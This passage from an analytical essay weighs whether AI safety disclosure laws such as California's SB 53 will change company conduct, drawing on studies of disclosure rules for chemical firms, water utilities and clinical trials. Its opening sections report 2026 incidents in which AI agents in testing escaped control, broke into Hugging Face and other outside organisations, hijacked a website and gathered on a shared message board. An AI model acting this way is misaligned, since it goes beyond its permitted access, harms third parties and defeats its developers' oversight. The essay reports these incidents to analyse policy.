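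If the court accepts California's argument about misleading assurances, companies already faced some risk of a lawsuit over their safety promises before 2026, and SB 53 made those promises easier to enforce. Under SB 53 the state need only show that a company broke its framework, not that its statement was likely to mislead anyone. A state can also act without a law written for frontier AI. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

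Criminal law is less help because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion would probably have violated the act if a foreign state had carried it out.

### Where the 2026 record came from

The table lists the main facts that emerged about agents escaping from tests and how each became public.

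| What became public | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents had attacked Hugging Face | 16 July | Hugging Face announced it |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | Days later | OpenAI announced it |
| Claude had gained access to three outside organisations | Summer | Anthropic announced it |
| About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board | Late August | OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access |
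| OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May | Early September | Reuters reported it |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times | November | The Attorney General investigated |

As far as outsiders can tell, none of these facts came from a report that a developer filed under SB 53 or the EU AI Act. The new duties did contribute to the record, though, because The Midas Project drew its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex from documents that OpenAI had published.

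The growth of the public record is therefore a poor measure of how companies behave. On the day the state filed its complaint, the public learned that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but all of them had happened earlier. A count of incidents by publication date would show a surge in November that reflects only the Attorney General's investigation.

Even that total of 80 may be too low, because it covers only the incidents OpenAI knew about. By the state's account, the company missed the Hugging Face attack until the victim told it. The total also cannot show that OpenAI is more careless than its rivals. The state investigated the company because of a major failure, and nobody has obtained an equivalent total from Google DeepMind, xAI or Anthropic.

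OpenAI's incident count also can't be converted into a failure rate, because the company has not published how many comparable tests it ran. The same count would mean it lost control in 1% of tests if it ran 8,000, or 10% if it ran 800. Incidents probably became more common in 2026 as agents grew more capable, even at companies that took as much care as before.

### Proposals to widen the duty to report

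In August, about a month after the attack, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It asked for stricter cybersecurity throughout development and for monitoring of models still in training or testing. The proposed monitoring concerns attempts to get past a third party's security, so the proposal might not cover a loss of control that stayed inside OpenAI's own network. The 80 incidents may include many of these.

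OpenAI had good reason to want its rivals to bear the same costs and delays. It said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect established companies from newer ones that are less able to afford the staff and technology. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often could not absorb compliance costs. Kimura also thought the rules might be needed anyway, and I see no conflict, since a rule can be good even if it helps the company that asks for it.

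## What disclosure laws did in other industries

The AI record covers only a couple of dozen companies and, for SB 53, less than a year. Researchers have studied similar promises and laws in industries with hundreds or thousands of regulated organisations, where it is much easier to tell a real change from chance. Of the four studies most relevant to the AI laws, two cover companies that promised to regulate themselves and two cover laws that required organisations to publish information.

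### The chemical industry's promise to improve

After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Americans' opinion of the chemical industry collapsed. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Members adopted more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets, moved at their own pace and graded their own progress. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. The association could expel a company that ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

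King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions that larger factories must report to a federal register, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic chemical counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what a plant of its size and type would normally release.

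Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. The safest reading of the evidence is that membership did not speed up their improvement and may or may not have slowed it. Before the programme began, members and non-members had been cutting their emissions at similar rates. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. Members also improved more slowly on a second measure, which compared companies with their peers, but that gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies.

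King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless companies look alike, so activists and regulators may have concentrated on non-members. They also mention more innocent explanations. For example, members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Responsible Care closely resembles the Seoul commitments, whose signatories also chose their own thresholds and faced no penalty. But King and Lenox could judge the programme only because a law already required members and non-members to report their emissions in pounds. AI has no agreed measure of harm that would allow a similar study. It also lacks a good comparison group, since the leading American developers all signed at Seoul. And because each AI company publishes a framework under its own name, it can't use membership to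 hide poor performance as easily as a chemical firm could.

A programme in the nuclear power industry seems to have worked better. After the Three Mile Island accident, power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees credited it with making accidents less likely. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet", and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox hypothesised that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge each company. SB 53's penalties come from an outsider, but that outsider depends on the companies for most of its information.

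By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since written, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

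### Water utilities that had to report to their customers

In 1996 Congress required every American community water supplier to produce an annual report on its water, including any violations of federal standards. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail them the report. Smaller suppliers could publish it in a local newspaper, and those with 500 customers or fewer could instead provide it on request.

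Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the larger suppliers, which had to mail their reports to customers, cut their total violations by 30% to 44%. The Transparency Policy Project, which tracks disclosure rules, reports that they estimated a 40% to 57% cut in severe health violations.

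The same two researchers and a third later tested the law nationally, using data on 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) paired each supplier that had to publish its report with a similar one that only had to provide it on request. It then used a difference-in-differences comparison of health violations before and after 1998 to estimate a 33% fall, or about 39 fewer violations a year per 1,000 suppliers from a starting level of about 119.

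This is far better evidence than anything available for AI. When Baker and colleagues tested false start dates for the law in each year from 1994 to 1997, they found no effect, so the two groups were probably not already diverging. The improvement also lasted until the data ended in 2001.

The national findings also differed from those in Massachusetts. Having to publish a report reduced violations, but having to mail it made no consistent further difference. Suppliers responded similarly whether their customers were rich or poor, Democratic or Republican. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that angry customers drove the change, and think it more likely that compiling the reports led suppliers' staff to improve water treatment. If so, publishing a report could make an AI company more careful even if hardly anyone outside read it.

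When Baker and colleagues left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, they could no longer detect an effect in their preferred model, so the larger suppliers may account for much of the effect. Government auditors estimated that states reported only 76% of health violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which supplied the data. Earlier research in Massachusetts had found suppliers timing or choosing their water samples to avoid detecting a violation. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because they would have had to read paper records from every supplier. Some of the 33% drop in violations could therefore be due to less detection instead of cleaner water.

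SB 53's public reports on new models resemble these water reports, but water suppliers cannot choose what counts as a violation. The government sets a numerical limit for each contaminant and requires regular tests. An AI company writes its own framework, so it can avoid violations by loosening it, roughly as a water supplier could if it set its own arsenic limit. Water suppliers also have a local monopoly, so a careful one does not lose customers to a careless rival. AI companies cited competition as a main reason for weakening their promises.

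Baker and colleagues ended their study period in 2001 because new water standards from 2002 would have made the comparison less clear. That left twelve years in which the rules were stable enough to study. AI models change every few months, and the frameworks for them often change within a year.

The number of companies may matter most. If five AI companies committed violations at the water suppliers' rate, they would commit about 0.6 a year in total. A law that cut this by a third would prevent one violation every five years, an effect too small to detect. AI companies fall short more often than that, but the example shows why a finding from 46,900 suppliers can't be repeated with five companies.

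### Clinical trials and fines that nobody had to pay

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of finishing the main measurements. For a decade, disagreements about which trials the law covered made it hard for outsiders to check compliance. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled most of these disagreements and allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each late trial.

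In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked every trial due to report results under the new rule by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, only 1,722 (40.9%) had reported on time, and 1,523 had not reported at all. The share reporting on time had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues calculated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but found no record of any fines. The FDA had told them that it aimed for voluntary compliance.

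The duty probably still had some effect. Many sponsors posted their results just before the deadline, which suggests the date mattered to them even without fines. Reporting also seems to have been less common before the 2017 rule, as the table shows.

| Trials examined | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|
| 13,327 that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 (Anderson and colleagues (2015), *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*) | 13.4% | 38.3% |
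| 4,209 due under the new rule by September 2019 (DeVito and colleagues) | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| Trials very likely to be covered and past their deadline in 2026 (FDA (2026)) | Not given | 70.4% |

These rows are only roughly comparable. DeVito and colleagues point out that the first study inevitably included some trials the law did not cover, which would have made compliance look worse than it was. But a study comparing reporting before and after the 2017 rule also found an improvement, especially among trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. George Tidmarsh, who co-wrote the study, described it while he was head of the FDA's drug centre (Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*). The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the rule.

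The FDA has continued to prefer reminders to fines. On 30 March 2026 it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers whose trial results appeared to be missing or incomplete, again asking them to comply voluntarily. The agency's website showed no fines for late results in the previous five years, according to the trade body RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. An earlier freedom-of-information request by Reshma Ramachandran of Yale and colleagues, also reported by RAPS, showed that the FDA had not notified most sponsors who were breaking the rules.

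SB 53's duty to publish a report by the day of release is similar to the duty to report clinical trial results. Both set a date, require a document that anyone can look for, and carry a fine that officials may choose not to impose. The trial rules are easier to check because ClinicalTrials.gov lists the trials and their completion dates, and sponsors are legally responsible for keeping their entries accurate, so outsiders can work out which results are late. SB 53 has no public list of covered models, which makes it closer to the trial law before 2017, when researchers disagreed about which trials were covered.

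Large AI companies will probably report on time more often than the 40.9% average for clinical trials. The sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time as those with the fewest, and companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% on time. An AI developer with more than $500 million in revenue has lawyers to track its deadlines. Few people notice when a small trial misses its deadline, but journalists notice within days if a major model is released without a system card.

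### Who keeps a promise to police itself

The last study is closest to what SB 53 attempts, which is to have the state enforce promises that companies wrote for themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) looked at American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the EPA and committed to police themselves, and the study examined which of them followed through.

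Plants kept their commitments more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that plants that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards. The evidence was strong for plants with clean records, but the study found none for plants with worse ones. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of plants that had made the commitment, which is reasonable for plants with good records but risky for the others.

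Short and Toffel's findings about surveillance seem to conflict with those of Shimshack and Ward, who found that fines raised compliance much more than inspections did. But Shimshack and Ward measured whether plants obeyed pollution rules, while Short and Toffel measured whether plants carried out a voluntary promise. A plant may obey a limit because it fears a fine, but do the extra work of checking itself only if someone is likely to notice. Neither pair of researchers randomly assigned plants to scrutiny. Regulators choose which plants to watch partly because of how those plants behave, so some of the apparent effect of watching could come from that choice.

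If the pattern holds for AI, companies that wrote frameworks before any law required one should keep their promises better than those that wrote them as legal deadlines approached. The companies with the worst records should benefit least from self-regulation. Both predictions are testable in principle, but with so few companies, one exception could reverse the result.

The comparison with AI is weakest on monitoring. EPA and state inspectors can visit a plant and measure what it releases. SB 53 provides for no routine inspections, although the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model. Outside groups may fill part of the gap. In *Virtue or Else*, Short told Ruvinsky that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". Groups such as The Midas Project already do this for AI, though they can see only what companies publish.

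### A starting expectation for the AI laws

These four studies alone, without evidence from AI companies, suggest that the AI laws will improve the publication of dated documents more than they improve conduct. Nearly 60% of covered trials missed their deadline when the FDA imposed no fines, but large sponsors did much better. All the companies with full duties under SB 53 are large, so it seems reasonable to predict that most of them would publish on time, with occasional lapses.

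The studies support estimates of the effect on conduct that range from no improvement to about a third fewer shortfalls. The low end comes from Responsible Care, which had no penalties in practice, and the high end comes from the water law. The effect of the AI laws will probably be in the lower half of the range, because the companies write most of the rules and nobody has an agreed way to measure the harm. A result nearer the high end is more likely if officials visibly check companies' claims, which California has barely begun to do.

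Reducing shortfalls by a third would be worthwhile, but the list has only six AI cases for 2025, so a year or two of data would not be enough to tell the top of the range from the bottom.

The expectation is also weak because the studies cover industries that differ from AI in ways that could bias it in either direction. The public watches each leading AI company far more closely than it watched any Massachusetts water utility, which might make disclosure work better. AI companies also compete harder and change their products faster, which might make it work worse. The four studies are also not a random sample of research on disclosure, and journals tend to prefer striking results. Good evidence from even a few AI companies, such as an outside audit of whether they had followed their frameworks before and after 2026, should count for more than all four studies.
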